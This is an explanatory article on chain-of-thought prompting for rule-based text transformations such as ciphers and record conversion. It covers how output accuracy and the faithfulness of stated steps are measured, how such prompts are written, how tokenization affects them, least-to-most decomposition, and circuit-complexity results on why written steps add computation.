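# Chain-of-thought prompting for rule-based text transformation: output accuracy and the faithfulness of the stated steps

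## What are structured text transformations and chain-of-thought prompts?

A structured text transformation is a task in which explicit rules determine exactly one correct output text for each input text. Decoding a cipher and converting a spreadsheet row into another file format are examples. Summarising an article or translating a poem is different, because many outputs would be acceptable. People give structured transformations to large language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece, and often tell the model to write out its steps first. A prompt that elicits those steps is a chain-of-thought prompt, and the text the model writes before its final output is the chain of thought.

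These tasks fall roughly into five families. The letter task below comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), and the other rows are simple examples.

| Family | Rule f | Input x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter operations | Join the last letters of the words | Amy Brown | yn |
| Ciphers | Move each letter three places back in the alphabet | fdw | cat |
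| Artificial language | Verb first, then subject, then object with -n; no articles; dog = miru, bird = osel, sees = tak | The dog sees the bird | tak miru oseln |
| Record and format conversion | Turn "surname, given name, year" into a JSON record, given name first | Lovelace, Ada, 1815 | {"given": "Ada", "surname": "Lovelace", "born": 1815} |
| Constrained editing | Replace "shall" with "must" and change nothing else | The tenant shall pay on the 1st. | The tenant must pay on the 1st. |

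In the record example, y is unique only if the rule specifies the order of the fields and the spacing, because JSON, a common data format, allows both to vary. Otherwise, whoever scores the output must treat the variants as equal.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) call a function "algorithmic" if a short program can represent it. In some of their experiments, the model was given only pairs of x and f(x) and had to infer the rule. In others, it also received the rule as program source code. One of those programs deletes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string, which is a structured text transformation. In practical use, people more often state the rule in English.

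### Tokens, direct answers and demonstrations

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often several letters long. This matters for rules about single characters. For example, Nye and colleagues put spaces between the digits of their numbers so that each digit became a separate token.

Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response r, one token at a time:

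p(r | prompt) = ∏ p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment as wrapping a question in a prompt, drawing a response, and applying an extraction function that picks out the answer. In direct answering, the response contains only the output. With a chain of thought, the response is r = (z, ŷ), where z is the intermediate text and ŷ is the model's output, which may or may not equal y. Every token of ŷ then depends, at least formally, on both the prompt and z, but whether z makes any real difference to ŷ has to be tested empirically.

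Telling a model to give only the answer does not reliably produce a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, strictly instructed 29 openly available models to give only the answer and show no working. A third of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, which is a few words. Not all long replies contain reasoning, however. Among long replies to a milder version of the request, a second model acting as judge found a reasoning step in 44% to 68%, depending on the benchmark. Most of the others only added text such as a restatement of the question. To get a direct answer, an experimenter has to write the opening of the reply and cut the model off soon after.

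A demonstration is a solved example placed in the prompt. Few-shot prompts contain several demonstrations, and zero-shot prompts contain none. An ordinary few-shot prompt for the letter task pairs "Lady Gaga" with "ya". A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt puts the steps between the two: the last letter of "Lady" is y, the last letter of "Gaga" is a, and joining them gives "ya". Wei and colleagues describe such a prompt as a set of triples of the form (input, chain of thought, output).

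The zero-shot version replaces the worked steps with a general instruction. The best-known wording, "Let's think step by step", comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The paper's procedure called the model once to produce the steps, then again with those steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the output.

Thinking mode is a built-in setting in which a model trained to reason writes a reasoning trace before it answers, without being prompted to.

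### Measuring output fidelity

Output fidelity is how closely the output matches what the rules prescribe, with nothing else changed, lost or added. The coarsest measure is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if every character is correct. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives an output with one stray space the same score as gibberish.

Nye and colleagues had a model trace small Python programs after a few demonstrations. The prescribed format put the final value under the name "output", but the model kept using "v0". Its accuracy was roughly zero by the original criterion and 26.5% once the experimenters accepted the value under "v0". Ariel and colleagues had human raters read 215 replies that a strict scorer had rejected and a lenient one had accepted, and the raters judged 98.1% of them correct.

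Those results support lenient scoring in arithmetic, where a correct answer is still correct outside its prescribed box. But in a file conversion, a misnamed field can break whatever program reads the file next. In most structured transformations the format is part of y, so the scorer should be strict about it.

Edit distance gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of ŷ and the first j characters of y. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise

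D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two characters in question agree and 1 if they differ. Suppose the correct decoding is "meet at noon" and the model writes "meet at moon". The distance is 1. Dividing by the length of 12 and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.92, while exact match gives 0. The weakness is that edit distance weighs all characters alike. Dropping the word "not" from a long contract costs four edits out of many thousands of characters, and it reverses a clause.

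Unlike both of these measures, round-trip comparison doesn't need the correct y. It applies the inverse rule to ŷ and checks whether the result is x. This works for ciphers and many format conversions, because their rules lose no information. It fails for the last-letter task, since many different names yield "yn". It can also pass a bad output. If a model shifts every letter by four places instead of three, and makes the same mistake when reversing the shift, it recovers x even though the cipher text is wrong. A model that copies the text unchanged in both directions also passes. It is therefore safer to have an ordinary program apply the inverse rule.

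### Output fidelity is not faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well the stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the output. A high score for output fidelity does not establish that the stated steps are faithful. What a model might write for "Amy Brown", where the right output is "yn", shows how output fidelity and faithfulness can differ.

| Combination | Written steps | Final output |
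|---|---|---|
| Right output, right steps | Amy ends in y, Brown ends in n, so yn | yn |
| Right output, wrong steps | Amy ends in m, Brown ends in n, so mn | yn |
| Wrong output, right steps | Amy ends in y, Brown ends in n, so yn | ny |
| Both wrong | Amy ends in m, Brown ends in n, so mn | mn |

To check step-answer consistency, a reader carries out the steps literally and compares the result with the final output. The model that writes "so mn" and then outputs "yn" fails this check even though its answer is correct, and the "y" must have come from something other than the written steps. The model that misreads the last letter of "Amy" as "m" and then outputs "mn" passes, and its steps, though wrong about the name, may still be a faithful record of how the error came about.

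Wei and colleagues checked by hand the steps a 137-billion-parameter model gave for school mathematics problems. Of 50 correct answers, 48 came with correct steps and two were right by coincidence. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had steps that were correct except for a calculation slip, a mistaken symbol or one missing step. A single slip is enough to make an output fail an exact match.

Even when the steps and the output are both correct, the model might have arrived at "yn" without the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracks how well a response is expected to turn out after each written step, and counts a step as consequential if it durably shifts that value by at least 0.1. Ordinary prompts typically produced at least one such step. When the prompt contained a cue, most chains of thought had none, and in one example the value stayed near its maximum throughout, although the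 text read like reasoning. Detecting steps that do not affect the outcome requires an intervention or a measurement of this kind, because their wording does not reveal it.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

The technique's modern history begins in 2021, when Nye and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate states of an algorithm in a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote out each column of the sum with its carry, then the total. Models trained this way on numbers of up to eight digits did better on nine- and ten-digit sums as they grew larger, while models without a scratchpad failed completely. In 2022 Wei and colleagues got similar behaviour from a handful of demonstrations with no extra training, though only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Kojima and colleagues then removed the need for demonstrations. Their one-sentence instruction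 raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on last-letter problems with four names from 0.2% to 57.6%. The size threshold has since fallen as developers tune models for step-by-step work, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

From late 2024, developers began training models to reason step by step without being prompted to. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained for chain of thought and kept its reasoning tokens hidden from users (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its precursor, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward) applied directly to a base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that the rewards depended on the accuracy and format of the model's responses, which grew longer as training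 went on. By late 2026, users can't turn off reasoning in some leading models. Anthropic lets them adjust only the depth of thinking in Claude Fable 5.2, but still lets them turn it off in Claude Sonnet 5.

### Asking for steps and switching on thinking mode

Prompting for steps changes the visible answer, whereas thinking mode triggers trained behaviour in separate text that the user may never see. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens but offers a summary instead of exposing them, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. Anthropic likewise never returns the raw chain of thought from Claude Fable 5, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

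The two controls work separately, and neither is fully reliable. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with thinking off or at its lowest setting. Adding "Think step by step" often brought visible reasoning back, but plenty remained without that sentence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking disabled, still showed explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. The form of the question also mattered a lot. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same problems in three forms for one model, it gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time when it only had to confirm a proposed solution, 10.5% when it chose from a list, and never when it had to produce the answer itself. A structured transformation supplies no candidate answers, so it is probably closest to the open-ended questions, although those in this study were all mathematical.

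Asking for steps apparently adds little accuracy in a model that already reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, calls the request unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hurt. Ariel and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues that found a negligible benefit for dedicated reasoning models. Ariel and colleagues' own experiment suggests one reason such gains look small. They tested the commercial model Qwen4-Max on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. A chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over a prompt that told the model to answer without working, and by 16.0 points over answers that the experimenters began and cut short. The model had replied at length to 79% of the questions when told to answer directly, so most of the benefit was already in that baseline.

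Demonstrations have also become less useful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that even improved worked examples gave strong models little or no benefit over a zero-shot prompt on two mathematics benchmarks.

Asking for steps still gives readers a record they can check against the output, which matters when the provider withholds the reasoning trace. But in thinking mode, the model writes those visible steps after the trace, which may already contain the finished output. The steps can then be correct and consistent with the answer without having produced it.

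## How is a step-by-step prompt for a transformation written?

A step-by-step prompt for a structured transformation has to specify both the output and the text the model writes before it. For example, three rules apply to the record "smith, JOHN; 3/7/2026". The given name goes first, names take title case (a capital letter, then lowercase ones), and the date, written day first in the input, changes to ISO form (year-month-day). The correct output is "John Smith; 2026-07-03".

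### Three prompts for one record

A prompt for direct answering contains the rules, the record and a request for the output alone:

```
Convert the record by these rules.
1. Put the given name before the surname, with one space
   between them and no comma.
2. Write each name with a capital first letter and the rest
   in small letters.
3. Write the date as YYYY-MM-DD. In the input, the day comes
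   first and the month second.
Keep the semicolon and the space after it. Change nothing else.
Write only the converted record.
```

Record: smith, JOHN; 3/7/2026
```

Many models write out steps even when the prompt says "Write only the converted record". Solved examples that show only the answer work better. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before a school mathematics problem, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. A stricter method is to write the opening of the model's reply, but Claude models from version 4.6 on reject such requests, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

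For a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the rules stay the same and a different instruction replaces "Write only the converted record":

```
Apply the rules in the order given. After each rule, write the
whole record as it then stands. Then write the finished record
on a last line that begins with "Output:".
```

"Let's think step by step" could stand in the same place, but it would leave the choice of steps to the model. A prompt with a demonstration keeps the new instruction and adds a worked record before the real one:

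```
Record: GARCIA, ana; 12/4/2025
After rule 1: ana GARCIA; 12/4/2025
After rule 2: Ana Garcia; 12/4/2025
After rule 3: Ana Garcia; 2025-04-12
Output: Ana Garcia; 2025-04-12

Record: smith, JOHN; 3/7/2026
```

The demonstration shows whether the day or the month comes first only if its date can be read both ways and the two readings give different outputs, as with 12/4/2025. An example with 25/4/2025 is also consistent with reading the month first whenever possible, because 25 cannot be a month. With 4/4/2025, both readings give the same output.

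### What each missing instruction permits

Most of the words in the direct prompt are there to exclude a particular wrong output.

| Instruction left out | Output that the prompt then permits |
|---|---|
| Given name first | Smith, John; 2026-07-03 |
| No comma between the names | John, Smith; 2026-07-03 |
| Title case | JOHN smith; 2026-07-03 |
| Day first in the input | John Smith; 2026-03-07 |
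| Two digits for month and day | John Smith; 2026-7-3 |
| Keep the semicolon | John Smith, 2026-07-03 |

The fourth error is the most dangerous because a program that checks only the format will accept it. It differs from the right output in two characters out of 22, and 7 March 2026 is a real date. Some newer models may output a question instead of a guess. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to request clarification where earlier models would make assumptions. That is welcome in a conversation, but in an unattended run over ten thousand records, it leaves questions in the output in place of records.

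An unambiguous rule can also produce output its author didn't want. Under rule 2 as written, "MCDONALD" becomes "Mcdonald". A model that writes "McDonald" breaks the rule, even though that spelling is better, so the author has to decide beforehand how to handle such names.

After writing the rules, the prompt writer chooses the unit of work, which is the piece of text that each step handles. Rule 1 applies to fields, rule 2 to letters, and rule 3 to the numbers between the slashes. If the unit doesn't match the rule, the output can be wrong. For example, if the model splits the record at its spaces, the pieces are "smith,", "JOHN;" and "3/7/2026", and swapping the first two gives "JOHN; smith, 3/7/2026", with the punctuation in the wrong places. A sensible default is the smallest unit that the rule mentions. Using a smaller one, such as spelling out the date character by character, makes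 the steps longer for no benefit.

The order of the rules happens not to matter for this record, because title case treats every name alike. Suppose, though, that rule 2 put a capital only on the first name in the record. Applied after the exchange, it gives "John smith". Applied before, it gives "Smith, john", which the exchange turns into "john Smith". Anthropic recommends numbered steps wherever order or completeness matters. A fixed order has a second use even when the rules commute. If s₀ is the input and fₖ is the k-th rule, then every intermediate state has exactly one correct value,

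sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁), with s₃ = y,

and a program can check each of them.

That check works only if the model writes each state in full. A model that notes only the changes ("name: John Smith; date: 2026-07-03") has to reassemble the record at the end, when it can change the semicolon to a comma or drop it. Full states use more tokens, but each is a copy of the previous one with a single change.

### Marking the final output

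A program that reads the reply has to find the output in it. The steps of a transformation contain several strings that look like outputs, so a search for anything formatted like a record would find four or five matches. The prompt therefore asks for the output on a line that begins with "Output:", with nothing after that line.

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) first took the last number in each reply to a mathematics problem as the answer, which misread about 15% of replies. For example, the script extracted 40 from "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)". Extraction succeeded more than 99% of the time when the script looked first for a "Final Answer:" marker and then for a boxed answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that widely used evaluation software also took the last number, which had made zero-shot prompts look worse than they were.

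Showing an answer marker in a demonstration may not be enough to make a model use it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B with one worked example that ended in a special marker. The model scored 3.0% when a script searched for the marker and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number. With sixteen examples, the script-based score rose to 81.1%. With one example and an explicit instruction about the answer format, it was 83.3%. The follow-up prompt then gave 83.4%, down from 86.9% without the instruction, so the instruction itself seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat.

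The marker should also come after the steps, because steps written after the answer cannot have produced it. Pushkin and colleagues show a reply from Llama 3.1 8B that opens with a wrong answer of 16 litres, derives the correct answer of 15, and then reaffirms 16.

### Why tokens hide letters

Title case is the only one of the three rules that applies to letters within words, and models do not receive words as letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, give the example of "linguistics", which becomes "ling", "u" and "istics", or 3321, 84 and 7592. Nothing about the number 7592 shows that its token ends in "s". Similarly, "JOHN" and "John" reach the model as different numbers, and only training can teach it that they share their letters. *Spelling Bee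 Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a model has to learn the same spelling many times over because such variants have different tokenizations. To address this, it changes the model by adding information about the first 16 bytes of each token to the token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model begins processing it.

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how much of a token's spelling an ordinary embedding contains by training small classifiers to predict each letter from it. They studied four models of about 7 billion parameters. For three of them, the classifiers got the first letter right more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. Classifiers that read the models' upper layers could predict almost every letter, so the models apparently reconstruct most of a spelling during processing. When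 asked to spell tokens, Llama 3 8B was correct for 94.41% of them and Amber, the weakest of the four, for 58.86%.

The difficulty persists in 2026 models. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on tasks that included counting the characters in English words. Without thinking mode, accuracy fell from 97.7% on one-token words to 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. With thinking mode, it fell from 100% to 75%. Longer words also have more letters to count, so the decline alone proves little about tokens. Comparing English with random strings of the same length gives better evidence. Tokenizers averaged about 3.2 characters per token in English but only 1.9 in random strings, which makes the individual letters of random strings more visible to the model. Across all the tasks, random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant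 difference. Another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference, so tokenization is one source of error among several.

A prompt can tell the model to spell a word out first, so that each letter is a separate token that later steps can refer to. For example, the model writes "JOHN" as "J O H N", lowercases the last three letters to get "J o h n", and joins the letters into "John". It makes sense to ask for this only when a rule works on letters.

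### Divide and conquer for single letters

Xiong and colleagues based a method on this remedy. They had noticed that a model that can spell a word may still fail to use the spelling. Gemma 2 9B spelled 97.4% of 814 words correctly, but when they asked it whether a word contained a given letter, its wrong "yes" answers outnumbered its right ones by more than ten to one for some letters.

The method has three stages. To insert "a" after every "e" in "hello", the model first spells the word ("h e l l o"), then edits the letters ("h e a l l o"), and finally joins them ("heallo"). Deletion and substitution work the same way. The test applied these edits, with randomly chosen letters, to the 1,000 most frequent English words and scored the outputs by exact match. Some baseline prompts gave one or four demonstrations that showed only finished answers. Another baseline, a zero-shot chain-of-thought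 prompt, asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final "Answer:" without naming any steps.

| Model and task | One demonstration | Four demonstrations | Chain of thought | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, deletion | 87.5% | 90.3% | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| GPT-3.5, insertion | 15.9% | 16.2% | 5.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5, substitution | 66.3% | 43.9% | 50.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, deletion | 83.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% | 91.8% |
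| GPT-4o mini, insertion | 38.2% | 40.4% | 46.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, substitution | 66.2% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 91.6% |

Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also improved on every task, but neither exceeded 77% on any. The contrast between the last two columns matters most for prompt design. It shows that what the steps operated on made far more difference than whether there were any steps. For GPT-3.5, a general request for reasoning did worse than a single demonstration on all three tasks, while naming the right unit of work raised insertion accuracy from 5.0% to 89.8%.

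Joining the letters remained the weakest stage. In a separate measurement of the stages without demonstrations, accuracy was 99.3% for spelling, 89.6% for editing and 63.6% for joining, and adding up to three demonstrations barely changed this. Some failures look like unwanted spelling correction. The model wrote "include" where the correct output was "iclude", and "movies" where it was "moviesq". In other failures the model stopped after the first match, so that replacing both letters "a" in "data" with "x" gave "dxta". Unwanted spelling correction is a hazard for records. If the source contains the misspelling "JONH", the three rules require "Jonh", but a model may well write "John".

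### Least-to-most prompting

The idea of prescribing a decomposition is older than this method. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a technique meant to help models solve problems harder than the ones in their demonstrations. The model first breaks a problem into easier subproblems, then solves them one at a time, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

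On the last-letter task, the first prompt turns "think, machine, learning" into a series of growing lists: "think", then "think, machine", then all three words. A second prompt shows how to extend an answer. Since "think, machine" gives "ke" and "learning" ends in "g", the longer list gives "keg". If aₖ is the answer for the first k words, each call has to compute only

aₖ = aₖ₋₁ followed by the last letter of word k.

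The comparison chain-of-thought prompt used the same two example lists but solved the second from scratch, collecting all the letters and joining them at the end. Zhou and colleagues tested both prompts on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, with 500 lists of each length.

| Words in the list | Answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
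| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Even when given more demonstrations, with eight independent examples, chain of thought reached only 38.4% accuracy on twelve-word lists, compared with 74.0% for least-to-most prompting. The remaining least-to-most errors were mostly letters dropped or doubled at a join, as when the model joined "dte" and "w" and produced "dte". If each join succeeded independently, 74.0% accuracy over the eleven joins of a twelve-word list would mean about 97% per join, so even a small error rate per join causes many failures in a long transformation.

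The most striking result came from SCAN, a benchmark that translates simple commands into sequences of actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) walks through the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first breaks it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in turn:

1. "look right" becomes TURN_RIGHT LOOK.
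2. "look around right" repeats that pair four times.
3. "look around right thrice" repeats the result three times, which makes twelve pairs.
4. "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and the full translation has 26 actions.

Zhou and colleagues had the model write repetitions compactly, as in "LOOK" * 2, and used a script to expand them. Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% of commands in the SCAN split that tests long action sequences, compared with 16.2% for chain of thought and 16.7% for demonstrations with answers only. Both step-by-step methods used the same 14 translation examples, so the difference came from decomposing the commands, which took eight more examples. So few examples were enough because a grammar of only 20 rules generates every SCAN command, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* notes. Unlike free text, file formats with a small, regular grammar resemble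 SCAN in this respect.

### Do newer models need hand-made steps?

Early research produced the rule of thumb that a prompt hand-written for the task often beats the generic "Let's think step by step", and *Agentic Large Language Models* still repeats it. Studies of newer models mostly point the other way. Pushkin and colleagues tested Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, on school mathematics. It scored at most 74.2% with human-written worked examples, 83.8% with the bare problem, and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step". The researchers suggest that human-written examples distract a capable model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style and format. The models' own correct solutions worked better as examples. With them, Mathstral reached 85.5% at best, still just below its score with "Let's think step by step" alone, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 81.4% to as much as 84.4%.

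According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, worked examples now mainly show the output format. Replacing half of their tokens with "XXX" left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B about the same or slightly higher in some settings. This fits with cipher experiments in which flawed examples work about as well as correct ones. Small and older models, such as Llama 2 7B, still solved more problems with examples than without them.

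Khan tested strict rules instead of examples. His prompt restricted the model to the numbers and relationships in the problem, barred it from using outside common sense, and required every calculation. GPT-4o scored 97% with this prompt and 93% with a plain request for steps. GPT-5 did worse with the strict prompt, scoring 94.00% against 96.36% on 1,317 problems, which Khan attributes to overly literal reading.

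All of this evidence comes from word problems, and it is doubtful how far it applies to structured transformations. Literal reading can hurt on a word problem, which requires some interpretation, but it is what a structured transformation calls for. The rules for the record therefore belong in the prompt however strong the model is, because even a strong model can't determine from 3/7 alone whether the month is March or July. A strong model may not need the procedure, such as the instruction to spell out "JOHN" before changing its case.

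The developers' current advice is compatible with this division. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters", and it moves the definition of the output format from the prompt to a separate setting, Structured Outputs. Anthropic also prefers a general request such as "think thoroughly" to a hand-written plan, and keeps manual chain-of-thought prompts as a fallback for when thinking is off. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal. Asking for the record after each rule is presumably safer, because it requests intermediate results rather than the model's thinking.

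The exact path of a transformation matters when the order of the rules changes the output or when someone needs to inspect the intermediate states. For inspection, Anthropic still recommends splitting the task into separate calls. The first call could apply rule 1 and return "JOHN smith; 3/7/2026", which an ordinary program could check. The second call would receive only that text and apply rule 2, so it would have to work from the intermediate state. In a single reply, the model might work from the original record instead.

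## Why might writing out steps make the output more accurate?

When a model writes "JOHN smith; 3/7/2026" after applying the first rule, that intermediate record becomes part of the input for the second. This might improve accuracy because written steps allow a longer sequence of dependent operations, store results where the model can copy them later, and add computation regardless of their content. But every extra step is also another chance to make a mistake.

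### A fixed number of layers for each token

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that process each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer combines information from a token with information from the tokens before it, so a result can pass through at most as many stages as there are layers before the model writes the next token. A longer prompt adds more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers.

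Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so one pass can start from the result of the previous one. With T written tokens, the longest sequence of dependent operations grows from about L, the number of layers, to about L × T. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth".

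Suppose a record has five fields, A B C D E, and the rules are to swap the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. The record becomes B A C D E, then B C A D E, then C B A D E. The first swap affects which fields the second one moves. A model may be able to work through three swaps within its layers, but it can't work through a hundred thousand unless some shortcut gives the final order without following the swaps one by one. Whether such shortcuts exist is a question in complexity theory.

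### What the theorems establish

Theorists treat one pass through the layers as a circuit of logic gates, whose depth is the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with gates that take at most two inputs, but with depth that may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, but theorists widely believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰ (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹).

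Feng and colleagues studied evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime so that each fits in one token. They proved that if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can solve either task directly at every input length. But a transformer of constant width can write out a correct derivation with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. In their experiments, models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on derivations learned to solve the problems, including some longer than those in training.

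In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) determined, for several growth rates, how many steps a model needs. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tightened the limit in the second row.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
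| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and updates its state once per input symbol. The five-field record is an example. Its states are the 120 possible orders of the fields, and its inputs are swaps.

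Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with T steps can simulate any circuit of T gates, because each written token can record the value of one gate. They applied this to lists of reorderings of five objects, which is the same problem as the record. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, direct answering fails on long enough lists, but a chain of thought as long as the list is enough. When they trained small transformers on this problem, accuracy without steps was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five objects. Models that were trained with the intermediate results as labels but couldn't write them down did worse than models that wrote steps, so the advantage did not come only from extra information during training.

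### Do the assumptions hold in late 2026?

TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ was still a conjecture in August 2026. That month, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) listed an even more basic question as open: whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would have settled that question, because P contains NC¹. If someone proved that TC⁰ = NC¹ instead, there would no longer be a theoretical reason to expect direct answering to fail on long lists of swaps, but the constructions that use steps would be unaffected.

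One version of the argument doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Li and colleagues proved that without written steps, transformers that use a fixed number of bits per number, as real models do, can solve only problems in AC⁰. AC⁰ is TC⁰ without majority gates, and it is known to exclude parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Such a transformer can compute parity if it writes about one step per character.

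The assumptions about the transformer itself are less secure. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that results of this kind are sensitive to modelling choices such as numerical precision and the type of attention (the mechanism that combines information across tokens). Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need idealised attention that weights some tokens equally and ignores the rest. Li and colleagues allow different parameters for each input length. The constructions also prove only that suitable parameters exist. Training may not find them, and a prompt may not make a model use them.

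### Which transformations are serial?

In a shift cipher, each output letter depends on one input letter, so a model can in principle work on all the letters at once. The same is true of changing case or replacing "shall" with "must". The theorems therefore give no reason to write out steps for these tasks, however long the text. They also give no reason to do so for the three rules of the earlier record. Each of those rules works on the result of the previous one, but three shallow computations in a row are still shallow. Steps are needed when the number of dependent changes grows with the input, as in a long list of swaps or a log of edits in which each position refers to the text as left by the earlier edits.

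The reorderings of four or fewer fields have enough mathematical structure that a shallow circuit can work out the result of any list of swaps, so five fields is the smallest hard case. When a direct answer is long, the model produces it over many passes and can use the part it has already written. If the task is to add a running balance to a list of payments, the output contains every intermediate state, and separate steps would only repeat those states. Steps matter most when the output omits them, as when it gives only the final order of the fields.

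In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the serial case by training small transformers to combine a list of reorderings of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 reorderings. Models that wrote the running result after each item were right every time, on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of thought with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% (chance is 1.7%). Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, also stayed at chance. This supports the advice to write the whole record after every rule.

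Without written steps, deeper models could track longer lists. After training with the correct running result at every position, two-layer models tracked about 8 items, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. But when He and colleagues described the same problem in words to Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which have dozens of layers, none exceeded 3% accuracy without a chain of thought, even on lists of four items. With a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B reached 62% on those lists. Without one, the models did equally badly on two related problems that shallow circuits can solve.

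Large general-purpose models can therefore need written steps on tasks far simpler than those for which the theorems prove steps necessary. If a transformation can be computed in parallel, a model could succeed without steps, but it may still fail.

### Written text as memory

Even where depth is not the obstacle, a written result saves the model from deriving it again. Feng and colleagues' proof relies on an operation they call conditional copying, in which attention finds the one earlier position that meets a condition and retrieves its content. Their derivations reduce an expression by one operation per line and copy everything else:

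```
2 × (3 + 4) − 5
2 × 7 − 5
14 − 5
9
```

This is the same format as writing the full record after each rule. In theory, a model could instead note only the changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, without ever writing out the whole tape. At each step, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that time. For a record, the equivalent is to search the list of changes for the latest version of each field. That takes more lookups than copying the previous line, and each lookup can go wrong.

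Memory can also help with parallel transformations. Once a model has spelled out a cipher text, it can look up each letter and shift it without having to recover the letter from a longer token in the same pass.

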